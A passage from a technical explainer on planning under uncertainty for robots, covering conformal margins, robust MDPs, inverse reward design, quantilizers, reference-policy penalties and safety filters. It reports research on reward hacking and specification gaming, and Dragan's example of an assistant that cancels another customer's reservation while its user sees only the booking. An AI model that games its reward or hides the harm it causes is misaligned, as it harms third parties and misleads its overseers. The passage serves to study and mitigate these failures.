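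The 99 per cent is an average over all the conditions in the data. Suppose the quay is wet on one day in five, and the robot's error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres on dry days and 20 on wet ones. With plenty of data, a 1 per cent limit gives a margin of about 33 centimetres. The risk is then about 0.05 per cent on dry days but 5 per cent on wet ones.

The recorded runs also have to resemble those the planner will choose. Errors recorded during gentle turns are a poor guide if the planner then chooses sharp ones. Similarly, Qu and colleagues' risk predictor performed much better on other drivers' crashes than on those of the planner that relied on it.

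*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the margin for each situation instead of using one margin for all conditions. The robot did not exactly meet its 99 per cent safety target because the network's estimates were imperfect.

### Dry-day data on a wet day

All these guarantees can fail when conditions differ from those in the data. If engineers collect data only on dry days, a 1 per cent limit gives the quay robot a margin of 23 centimetres. On a wet day, when the standard deviation doubles, its risk rises to 12 per cent. The normal formula, a well-fitted ambiguity tube and conformal prediction all have this problem, and more dry-day data would not help.

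The crude bound from mean and variance would have given a margin of about a metre. With that margin, the risk on the wet day would still be at most 3.9 per cent, and far below 1 per cent if the errors were normal. Methods that remove excess clearance also remove this accidental protection.

Robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies to planning, allows for conditions that differ from those in the data by up to a set amount. One common measure of the difference is the share of probability that must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. If that share is d, the risk can rise from δ to at most δ + d. Between the dry and wet days d is about 32 per cent, so no finite margin can guarantee a 1 per cent risk against every change of that size. To make that guarantee with a finite margin, designers have to know more about how the conditions might change.

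A robot can also adjust its margin while it drives. After each step, a typical rule adds

η·(miss − δ)

to the margin, where "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With a 1 per cent limit, one miss widens the margin as much as 99 successes narrow it, so in the long run about 1 per cent of errors exceed the margin even if conditions change. But the margin widens only after a miss. With η at 1 centimetre, going from the 23 centimetres suitable for a dry day to the 47 needed on a wet one takes at least 24 misses. When the planned path runs right along its limit, any of them could put the robot in the canal.

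*CoCoNav* (2026) tested conformal margins in crowds that differed from the data. With eight pedestrians, two controllers reached the goal in every run, and the faster averaged 28.8 seconds. Another conformal method took 58.6 seconds because its margins had become too wide. *CoCoNav* also tested how strictly the planner should enforce a margin. Nearly rigid limits led to erratic trips that averaged 46.8 seconds. Soft limits alone cut the average to 26.8 seconds but gave the smallest clearance, 0.52 metres. *CoCoNav* therefore relaxes the limits during the search and then checks the resulting plan.

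## Does planning for the worst case help, and what does it cost?

A margin based on dry-day data can fail on a wet day, and designers often don't know how likely a wet day is. They can define an uncertainty set, which contains all the models they consider possible, and have the planner prepare for the least favourable one. Gracia and colleagues' ambiguity tube applies this idea to position errors, and a robust MDP applies it to the transition probabilities of the whole world model.

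In a robust MDP, the value of a policy is what it would earn under the worst model in the set:

robust value of π = minimum over models P in the set of V(π, P)

The planner picks the policy with the highest robust value. Suppose the exposed part of the quay has ten paving slabs. In the model, each slab has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a fall, or 0.1 per cent for the route, but the engineers think any slab could be worn smooth, which would raise its chance to 0.2 per cent. With the model's figures, the quay costs 42 and the courtyard 70. In the worst case, all ten slabs are worn, the chance of a fall is 2 per cent and the quay costs 80. The robust planner therefore goes through the courtyard. If the slabs are sound, the detour wastes 28 seconds on every trip.

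An uncertainty set changes the probability of a fall used in planning, so unlike a higher penalty for a fall, it can help even if the model's original probability is zero.

### Finding the worst case one state at a time

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. It became practical in the early 2000s, when Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to calculate the worst case separately for each state. Their methods use the robust Bellman equation:

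V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + g · min over P in U(s, a) of E_P[V(s′)] ]

Here V(s) is the best worst-case value from state s, U(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state s′, and E_P is the average under distribution P. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise to one worth 6, for an average of 9.6. If up to 20 per cent of the probability may be misplaced, then in the worst case that share moves from the best outcome to a failure worth 0, and the average drops to 7.6.

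For common kinds of uncertainty set, planning for the worst case adds little more computation than sorting the outcomes by value. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's timings, the robust version of one standard algorithm took about twice as long as the ordinary version with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

The shortcut requires the uncertainty set to be rectangular, meaning the probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. Without this condition, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof uses a system that earns a reward in only one state. The worst model keeps the system away from that state for as long as possible, and the delay can reach a certain limit only if some tour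 visits every state once before returning. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

### Why the plans are too cautious

Real errors are often linked. Suppose the robot goes out along the west bank of the canal and returns along the east bank. A steady west wind pushes it towards the water on the way out and away from the water on the way back, but a planner with a rectangular set assumes that the wind blows towards the water both times. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, gives a medical example in which a patient's genes affect how the illness develops at every stage, so the errors at different stages are related.

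Even when errors are unrelated, they rarely all take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, used this to make protection cheaper in linear optimisation problems. Their method guards against a chosen number of uncertain quantities reaching their worst values and leaves the rest at their estimates. Suppose a route has 100 stretches, and each may take up to one second more or less than expected. Full protection requires a reserve of 100 seconds. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of exceeding a reserve of G seconds is at most

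exp(−G²/200)

so 31 seconds are enough for at least 99 per cent of trips.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) applies the same idea to MDPs by limiting the number of states where the model may be wrong. If each of 100 states has an independent 1 per cent chance of deviating from its estimate, the paper's formula gives at least a 99 per cent chance that no more than five do. With a limit of three worn slabs, the worst-case chance of a fall on the quay is 0.67 per cent, the quay route costs 53, and the robot uses it again.

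The limit is only safe if the deviations are independent. If rain makes all ten slabs slippery at once, the rectangular set's seemingly excessive caution is justified. Mannor and colleagues prove that the calculation becomes NP-hard again if the deviating states are fixed in advance and the planner can't observe them. It is tractable if the planner sees each deviation after it happens, because the planner can then keep count of how many are still allowed.

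### A gambler and a frozen lake

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) added worst-case calculations to Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated futures and explores the promising branches further. One test was the gambler's problem, in which a player starts with 5 units and tries to reach 10 by betting any whole number of units at even money. The planner assumed one probability of winning each bet and then played with a different one.

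When the assumed chance was 50 per cent or more, the standard planner made a single large bet, which did badly when the true odds were lower. The robust planners tended to make a series of smaller bets, and their success rate was steadier.

Smaller bets can't be the reason for an advantage at poor odds, however. The exact chances of reaching 10 units are:

| Chance of winning each bet | One bet of 5 units | Repeated bets of 1 unit |
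|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 12% |

A planner that assumed a 60 per cent chance of winning and solved the game exactly would make small bets. One that planned for a chance below 50 per cent would stake everything at once, because a long series of bets at poor odds almost always ends in ruin. The standard planner's large bet is therefore probably due to its limited search of 2,000 simulated games as well as to wrong odds.

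The other main test was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, where a move sometimes goes in a random direction. The table shows how often the planners reached the goal when the true chance of slipping was 30 per cent. The robust planner in the table is the one that measured model error by Wasserstein distance, and it did best overall.

| Chance of slipping that the planner assumed | Standard planner | Robust planner |
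|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 72% |
| 10% | 41% | 68% |
| 20% | 22% | 45% |
| 30% (correct) | 10% | 32% |

Both planners did far better with a model that ignored slipping than with the correct model. An exact planner would do better with the correct model, so the search probably handled random outcomes poorly. The robust planner helped most when the model was right or nearly right, and made almost no difference when the model ignored slipping. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that planning for the worst case protects against model error. Dam and colleagues also tried a robust planner based on total variation, the share of probability assigned to the wrong outcomes, but it barely improved on the standard planner.

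### Robust Sparse Sampling

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test. The older Sparse Sampling method tries every action, samples several possible next states for each, and repeats this to a fixed depth. Robust Sparse Sampling replaces the average over those states with a worst-case average.

Their frozen lake was an eight-by-eight grid where the agent moved in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time. The planner's model was correct except next to holes, where it overstated this chance by a set amount. The table gives the average discounted return over 1,000 runs:

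| Overstatement next to holes | Sparse Sampling | Robust Sparse Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| 20 points | 0.123 | 0.171 |
| 40 points | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 60 points | 0.080 | 0.118 |

With the true model, Sparse Sampling scored 0.249. The robust planner recovered part of the loss at every error size except 10 points, where the difference could be due to chance. But it had unusually good information. It was given the exact maximum size of the error, and it used worst-case calculations only next to the holes, where the model was wrong.

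In a second task, the planner had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Random disturbances were much stronger in two narrow bands, 2 to 3 centimetres on either side of the centre, and the model left this out. When the extra disturbance was mild, the robust planner did worse than the standard one. As the disturbance grew, the robust planner's return stayed nearly constant and the standard planner's fell below it.

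Both methods can look only a few steps ahead because the number of branches grows so quickly. With four actions and 50 samples per action, a search three steps deep has 8 million branches at its last level, and a fourth step would raise that to 1.6 billion. Shazman and colleagues list this as one of the main limitations, along with the fact that using rectangular sets makes the planner cautious.

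Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems where a decision-maker chooses when to stop and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets built for 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy lost about 15 per cent of the reward if the estimated model was right. Under the worst model in the set, its value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The robust policy was bound to do better there, since it was optimised for the same set, but the size of the gap suggests that a modest loss of reward can provide a lot of protection. Iyengar attributes the result to the two policies choosing differently in only a few critical states.

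### Staying away from the model's mistakes

A planner can also avoid the parts of the world that its model describes badly, without calculating a worst case. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduces CMAX, which does this while the robot is working. Whenever an action has a different result from the one the model predicted, CMAX raises the cost of that action in that state to the total number of states. Ordinary actions cost at most 1, so the planner then tries any route without known errors first. CMAX doesn't change the model, which is useful when engineers can't easily correct it, for instance because a robot arm is lifting an object of unknown weight.

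Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal if there is always a route from its current position that avoids every error discovered so far. On a map with 100 states and five wrongly modelled actions, it needs at most 600 moves, provided it can search the whole map before each one. The proof does not cover the canal example, because a robot that discovers the slippery slab by falling in has no route left. CMAX also penalises actions that turn out better than modelled as heavily as those that turn out worse. A successor, CMAX++ (2021), learns the true cost of wrongly modelled actions from experience, so the robot can use them on later attempts if they are worthwhile.

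MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) applies pessimism before the robot acts. It trains several world models on the same recorded data. Where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, it replaces the predicted outcome with a halt state that carries a large penalty. A policy trained in this altered model tends to stay where the data are plentiful. MOPO, published the same year, uses a gradual penalty instead:

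adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated model error

RAMBO (2022) is closer to a robust MDP. It trains the world model to make the policy's outcomes worse while still fitting the recorded data.

MOReL and MOPO need a good estimate of where the model is wrong. But world models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, as Bakshi and Bose's scorers did. If all the data come from dry days, several models may predict nearly the same braking on the quay and all be wrong when it rains.

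### The freezing robot

Preparing for every possibility can leave a robot with no acceptable plan. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, and could drift sideways at up to half a metre per second. If they meet in three seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the middle, which leaves half a metre beside each wall. A robot 60 centimetres wide is too wide for either gap, so it treats every way past as unsafe and stops, although in practice the two would easily pass each other.

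Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They argued that predicting each pedestrian's path more accurately would not solve it, because in a dense enough crowd even perfectly predicted paths may leave the robot no gap. People get through such crowds by making room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together, and gave a low probability to combinations in which any two come too close. The planner can then choose a path that will clear because people step aside.

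This replaces a worst-case assumption with the assumption that people will cooperate. A pedestrian looking at a phone may not step aside, leaving the robot less clearance than it planned for. Fraichard suspected that the wheelchair in Ulm depended on the same kind of cooperation.

### When the truth lies outside the set

A robust plan protects only against the models in its set. Suppose the engineers assume that a worn slab has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a fall. The worst-case chance of a fall along the whole quay is then 1 per cent, the route costs 60, and the robust planner takes it. If the true chance per slab is 5 per cent, the robot falls as often as it would with an ordinary planner.

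Statistical methods can build a set that contains the true model with a stated probability. Grand-Clément shows that a policy planned for the worst case in that set then achieves its worst-case value with at least that probability. But such a set, like a margin calculated from recorded errors, is reliable only in the conditions that produced the data. Shazman and colleagues describe reliably estimating the size of the error as an open problem. Enlarging the set indefinitely doesn't help, because once every route is certain to fail under some model in the set, the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

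Robust satisficing avoids choosing the size of the set in advance. Yakov Ben-Haim developed it as part of info-gap decision theory. Designers state what performance they would accept, and the planner picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error before falling short:

tolerated error of a plan = largest h such that every model within h of the estimate gives acceptable performance

Suppose the courtyard has a gate that the planner expects to be open, and finding it locked adds 100 seconds. If the designers accept an average of 60 seconds per trip, the courtyard is too slow even with the gate open. The quay meets the target as long as the chance of a fall is at most 1 per cent, so the planner chooses the quay. If the designers accept an average of 100 seconds, the quay meets the target as long as the chance of a fall is at most 3 per cent, which is 2.9 percentage points above the estimate.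 The courtyard meets it as long as the gate is locked on at most 30 per cent of trips, so the planner chooses the courtyard because it allows a larger error.

The method is mathematically close to planning for the worst case. If performance changes smoothly with the error, the plan it chooses is also the best worst-case plan for an uncertainty set of size h. The two differ in practice because an operator may find it easier to name an acceptable journey time than the largest possible model error.

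Choosing the option with the larger tolerance for error still depends on the estimate and on how designers compare different kinds of error. Here, a percentage point of error about the gate counts the same as one about falling. If a caretaker actually locks the gate every other day, the courtyard averages 120 seconds and misses the target, despite having by far the larger tolerance.

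## Can a planner allow for errors in its own reward?

An uncertainty set can contain reward functions as well as world models. The planner then treats the written reward as one of several that the designers might have meant, and looks for a plan that does acceptably well under all of them. To build such a set, it needs a way to work out which other rewards they might have meant.

### The written reward as evidence

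*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer pictures some situations and writes a reward that produces good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but little evidence of what they want in others.

Inverse reward design turns this into a probability calculation. Let w be a possible true reward and M the setting the designer had in mind. The method assumes that the chance of the designer writing a particular proxy is proportional to

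exp(β × true value, under w, of the behaviour the proxy produces in M)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w given the proxy) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy given w and M)

Suppose a robot has to reach a target, and the designer can write only two rewards. One sends the robot around by a dirt path, and the other sends it straight across the grass. If the designer minds worn grass, the dirt path is truly worth 10 and the grass route 6. If not, the dirt path is still worth 10, but the grass route is worth 12. The designer writes the dirt-path reward. With β = 1, a designer who minds worn grass has a 98 per cent chance of writing it, and one who doesn't has a 12 per cent chance. If the two kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, the planner now puts the chance that the designer minds worn grass at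 89 per cent.

Then the robot comes across lava, which did not exist in M. The robot would have behaved the same way in M whether lava is truly worth −1,000 or +5, so both percentages stay the same. The written reward therefore gives the planner no information about lava, even if it assigns lava a value of zero.

A planner that is unsure how bad lava is won't necessarily avoid it. If it maximises the average over all possible rewards, it behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the average reward with a more cautious score on a small grid, where a tile of unknown value lies on the short way to the goal. With the average reward, crossing the tile scored 8.0 and going round it scored 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the score for crossing fell to 2.7 and the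 planner went round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. Their planner samples possible true rewards and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the planner chooses a path around it.

### Lavaland

The experiment used simulated maps. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. The outcome measured was how often the robot's route touched lava.

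In the simplest version, the robot could identify every terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed on the designer's map, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. In the two hardest versions, the robot had only 50 numbers for each cell and no lava detector. The designer's reward came from 1,000 labelled examples of dirt, grass and target, either directly or through a classifier that first assigned each cell to one of those three types.

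Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their planner reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and did so far more often than a planner that took the written reward literally. It did nearly as well with the raw numbers. Using the classifier made the task much harder for both planners, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the planner could detect anything unusual.

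The worst-case calculation worked better when done separately for each cell than for the whole path. The planner had only a limited sample of rewards, and in the cell-by-cell version, one reward that penalises lava is enough for the worst case to penalise it too. This adds caution, as rectangular uncertainty sets do, because a different reward can be the worst one in each cell.

The experiments used small grids and a simulated designer, and the true reward was a weighted sum of terrain features, as the planner assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. For example, if the robot described each terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would express what the designer wants.

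### A safe default

Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot can cross a bridge or wait, and two rewards are possible:

| | Crossing | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 4 | 1 |
| Reward B | 2 | 3 |
| Worst case | 2 | 1 |
| Reward A, measured from waiting | 3 | 0 |
| Reward B, measured from waiting | −1 | 0 |
| Worst case, measured from waiting | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting the value of waiting from both options doesn't change how either reward ranks them, but it changes the planner's choice from crossing to waiting. So someone has to choose the zero point. If it is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure. If it is typical behaviour on the designer's map, the robot falls back on familiar routes. The second choice worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps still had such routes.

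Staying put is a sensible default for a robot in a courtyard, but not for one on a cycle path or for a drone in the air. The robot also avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. After the first snowfall, every route across the city may seem as dangerous as lava, and the robot may not move at all, like one that freezes in a crowd.

The planner can resolve some of these cases by asking a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the most important use of their method to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method by having the designer compare possible rewards.

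A planner can also adjust its caution as the robot moves. *TravSUITE* (2026) learns a range of possible costs for each patch of terrain from demonstrations, and its planner uses the average of the highest costs in that range. The planner becomes more cautious above a set speed and less cautious below another. This helps a vehicle that has stopped for no good reason, but it also makes a vehicle accept more risk when it has slowed down because the ground is dangerous.

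### When people don't act as the planner assumes

Inverse reward design relies on an assumption about how people write rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do, relies on an assumption about how they act. In both cases, a wrong assumption leads to a wrong reward.

The quay formula from earlier shows how. A walker who considers a fall as bad as a 2,000-second delay, and who knows the risk, keeps 1.06 metres from the water. Suppose the walker believes the risk is a tenth of what it is, and so keeps only 0.36 metres away. A planner that assumes the walker knows the true risk infers that a fall is only as bad as a 200-second delay. It then takes the robot along the same line, where the robot has a 1.5 per cent chance of falling in. Watching more walkers with the same misconception makes the planner more confident in the wrong figure.

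Small differences in behaviour can also greatly change the inferred penalty. In this example, it doubles with every extra 21 centimetres that people keep from the edge, so if they tended to walk slightly closer for the view, the estimate would be considerably too low.

Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the problem in general in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does. The usual models treat people as optimal apart from some randomness. For these models, they prove that the error stays small only if people behave exactly as the assumed model would with a slightly different reward. The mistaken walker instead behaves like a well-informed one with a very different reward. They conclude that even a very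 mild error in the assumed model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

The planner can't simply learn the walker's misconceptions from the same data. Someone who walks close to the water may underestimate the risk or may not mind getting wet, and the planner can't tell which from the path alone. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations doesn't resolve such ambiguities either.

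Inverse reward design can also infer the wrong thing from the reward a designer chose. Knox and colleagues found that designers often adjusted a driving reward until the car drove satisfactorily. If the car still crashed occasionally in training and the designer kept the reward, the method counts that choice as evidence that crashes matter little.

Anca Dragan, one of the researchers behind inverse reward design, returned to these problems in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She gives the example of an assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It replaces another customer's reservation, and the user, who sees only the booking, approves. She also describes features that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones, so a planner trained only on small amounts learns to favor larger ones. Keeping a range of possible rewards helps with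 that second kind of mistake, as it does in the lava example. In Dragan's view, it doesn't help when people's feedback is systematically biased, because the whole range then shifts in the wrong direction.

### Choosing at random from trusted plans

A planner can also limit the damage from a wrong reward without trying to infer the right one. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which start from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the routes human drivers take. A quantilizer ranks the plans by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

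A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In the worst case, all the harmful plans are in the top-scoring share q, and each becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. Among all methods that respect this limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy reward, because it gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

Suppose trusted routes take 70 seconds on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 seconds. One route in 10,000 ends in the canal, at a cost of 2,000 seconds, and the proxy counts only time:

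| Share q | Average trip time | Highest possible chance of a fall | Highest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copy the trusted routes) | 70.0 s | 0.01% | 70.2 s |
| 50% | 62.0 s | 0.02% | 62.4 s |
| 10% | 52.5 s | 0.1% | 54.5 s |
| 1% | 43.3 s | 1% | 63.3 s |
| 0.1% | 36.3 s | 10% | 236.3 s |

If the proxy is right, the quantilizer sacrifices speed without any benefit. The fastest of 10,000 such routes would take about 31.5 seconds, while the top tenth would average 52.5 seconds.

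Choosing q is difficult because the trip times improve all the way down the table. An operator who sees no falls in the first 50 trips at 1 per cent might well try 0.1 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a lower q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. It also asks where trusted distributions would come from.

The guarantee weakens when the planner applies the rule at every step. Suppose a trusted policy veers left or right at random every metre, and the robot falls in only if it veers left ten times in a row, which happens on one trip in 1,024. If left is always slightly faster, a planner that chooses from the top half of the actions at each step always goes left, and the robot is certain to fall in. Choosing from the top half of complete ten-metre paths at most doubles the original risk. Choosing step by step would also at most double the harm if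 the harm added up from one step to the next. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend quantilizers to MDPs, and gives a method whose computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring share of human demonstrations, beat the ordinary learners on all three tasks. However, imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing on two of the tasks. On the hopping robot task, imitating only the top 1 per cent worked substantially better than imitating them all.

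Carey also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the proxy can underrate a plan. Suppose half the trusted routes give cyclists extra room, a hidden benefit of 10, and the other half cut them off, a hidden harm of 10. These cancel out on average across the trusted routes. But if the routes that cut cyclists off are faster, a planner choosing from the top half will always pick one of them, causing a hidden harm of 10.

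*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot-arm experiment with a softer version of the same idea. A trained policy proposed 75 short action sequences at a time, and a simulator with deliberately wrong physics scored them for safety and progress. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, always taking the top-scoring sequence led to safe completion in 48.7 per cent of attempts. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring sequences more likely to be picked, raised this to 53.0 per cent and cut safety violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. The policy without any selection completed 43.8 per cent safely. Choosing too randomly lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so the difference of about four points in safe completion between the two selection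 methods could be due to chance.

### Staying close to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why a reward can look sound and still fail when a planner optimises it. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward (with correlation r) over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does. Their definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', under which nearly any imperfect proxy is hackable.

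In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, for example, average speed and journey time are correlated as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The correlation disappears when a car stops indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

The remedy is to penalise the planner for departing from the reference policy. The departure, d, is the distance used in Bakshi and Bose's theorem, here calculated from how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. It is zero if the two policies behave identically.

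With gains in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²)·d)/r

provided the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part, whose average can change by at most d.

If the proxy's values are normally distributed and the new policy keeps to the best-scoring quarter of what the reference policy does, the formula guarantees a true gain when r is above 0.68. The threshold rises to 0.96 if the new policy keeps to the best-scoring 1 per cent.

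It matters that d counts the situations a policy gets into as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step looked almost identical action by action, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared both ways of measuring departure. The table shows the true reward in four simulated tasks, including one where a robot waters tomatoes:

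| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on situations and actions prevented the collapse in every task. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in the epidemic task it achieved only 11 per cent. In a fifth task, which trained a chatbot on a learned reward, the penalty kept the result slightly above that of the reference policy.

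However, these figures use whichever penalty strength gave the most true reward, and designers usually can't measure true reward. *MONA* (2025) notes that the right strength is hard to judge when a system's supervisors can't detect reward hacking. Bakshi and Bose's rule for planners sets the strength from ranked proposals, but someone has to rank them correctly.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is tighter than the older bound, but algebra shows that it guarantees a gain in exactly the same cases. Their policies did better in the worst case, as expected. They still had to guess the correlation r, and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features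 lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from training.

A high correlation can also mislead. Suppose the reference policy always takes the robot through the courtyard, and the reward leaves out falls. The two rewards then match on everything the reference policy does, so r is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. Only the condition against doing anything new keeps the robot off the quay. In practice, a neural network has to learn what counts as new. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with the original method still reached situations the reference policy never reached, and that training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

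Correlation is also a poor measure of rare, extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising a proxy backfires depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal. When very large gaps are not rare enough, strong optimisation can lower the true value.

### Trusted policies with thin margins

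Both quantilizers and penalties for departure measure safety against a trusted policy, which may keep little clearance. Suppose people walk along the quay at distances spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the water. By the quay formula, someone taking one of these routes at random has a 0.28 per cent chance of falling in. If routes closer to the water are faster, the fastest tenth are all within 60 centimetres of it, and their average risk is 0.82 per cent. That is nearly three times the original risk, though well within the quantilizer's tenfold limit.

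A proximity penalty like Hao's would counteract this if the designers knew that the water was the danger. The limit is also a fair comparison with people only if the robot follows a route as accurately as they did. If it steers less accurately, the same 50 centimetres give it a smaller safety margin, and its risk can exceed ten times theirs even if it takes only routes that people have walked safely.

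## Can a separate safety check keep the margin?

Engineers can also leave the planner unchanged and add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The planner looks for the fastest route, and the filter replaces any action that could lead to a failure. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which applies the idea to generative AI, lists three parts of a safety filter: a monitor that evaluates proposed actions, a fallback policy that can take over, and a rule for intervening.

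*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that an action that breaks no limit now can still make a later disaster unavoidable, as with the quay robot that planned only one second ahead on wet stone. A filter therefore allows an action only if a safe continuation exists afterwards. If the robot starts with a safe continuation and every permitted action preserves one, it will always have one, whatever the planner proposes.

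### Approaching a wall

The simplest case is a robot driving towards a wall, with full braking as its fallback. At speed v and with braking power a, it needs v²/2a to stop. If the wall is d metres away, a safe continuation exists as long as

v ≤ √(2·a·d)

With the quay robot's dry braking of 2 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 1.79 metres per second at 80 centimetres from the wall and 0.63 metres per second at 10 centimetres. The filter brakes when the robot reaches the limit and otherwise does not restrict the planner.

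If the brakes are weaker than the filter assumes, a robot travelling at the limit hits the wall at

impact speed = v·√(1 − true braking/assumed braking)

Overestimating the braking power by 1 per cent makes the robot hit the wall at 10 per cent of its original speed, and overestimating it by 10 per cent raises that to 30 per cent. On wet stone, where the robot has a quarter of its dry braking power, it hits the wall at 87 per cent. Small errors matter this much because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of the stopping distance.

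Delays also lower the limit. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, the permitted speed at 80 centimetres falls from 1.79 to 1.36 metres per second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that guarantees derived for continuous time don't automatically hold when a filter acts at intervals or with a delay.

### Finding the states to avoid

A car that steers, slides and meets gusts of wind has no such simple formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the limit numerically. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe it as a game in which the controller steers away from a hazard and a disturbance pushes towards it. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest hazard, negative inside the hazard. The value V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. In small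 time steps,

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

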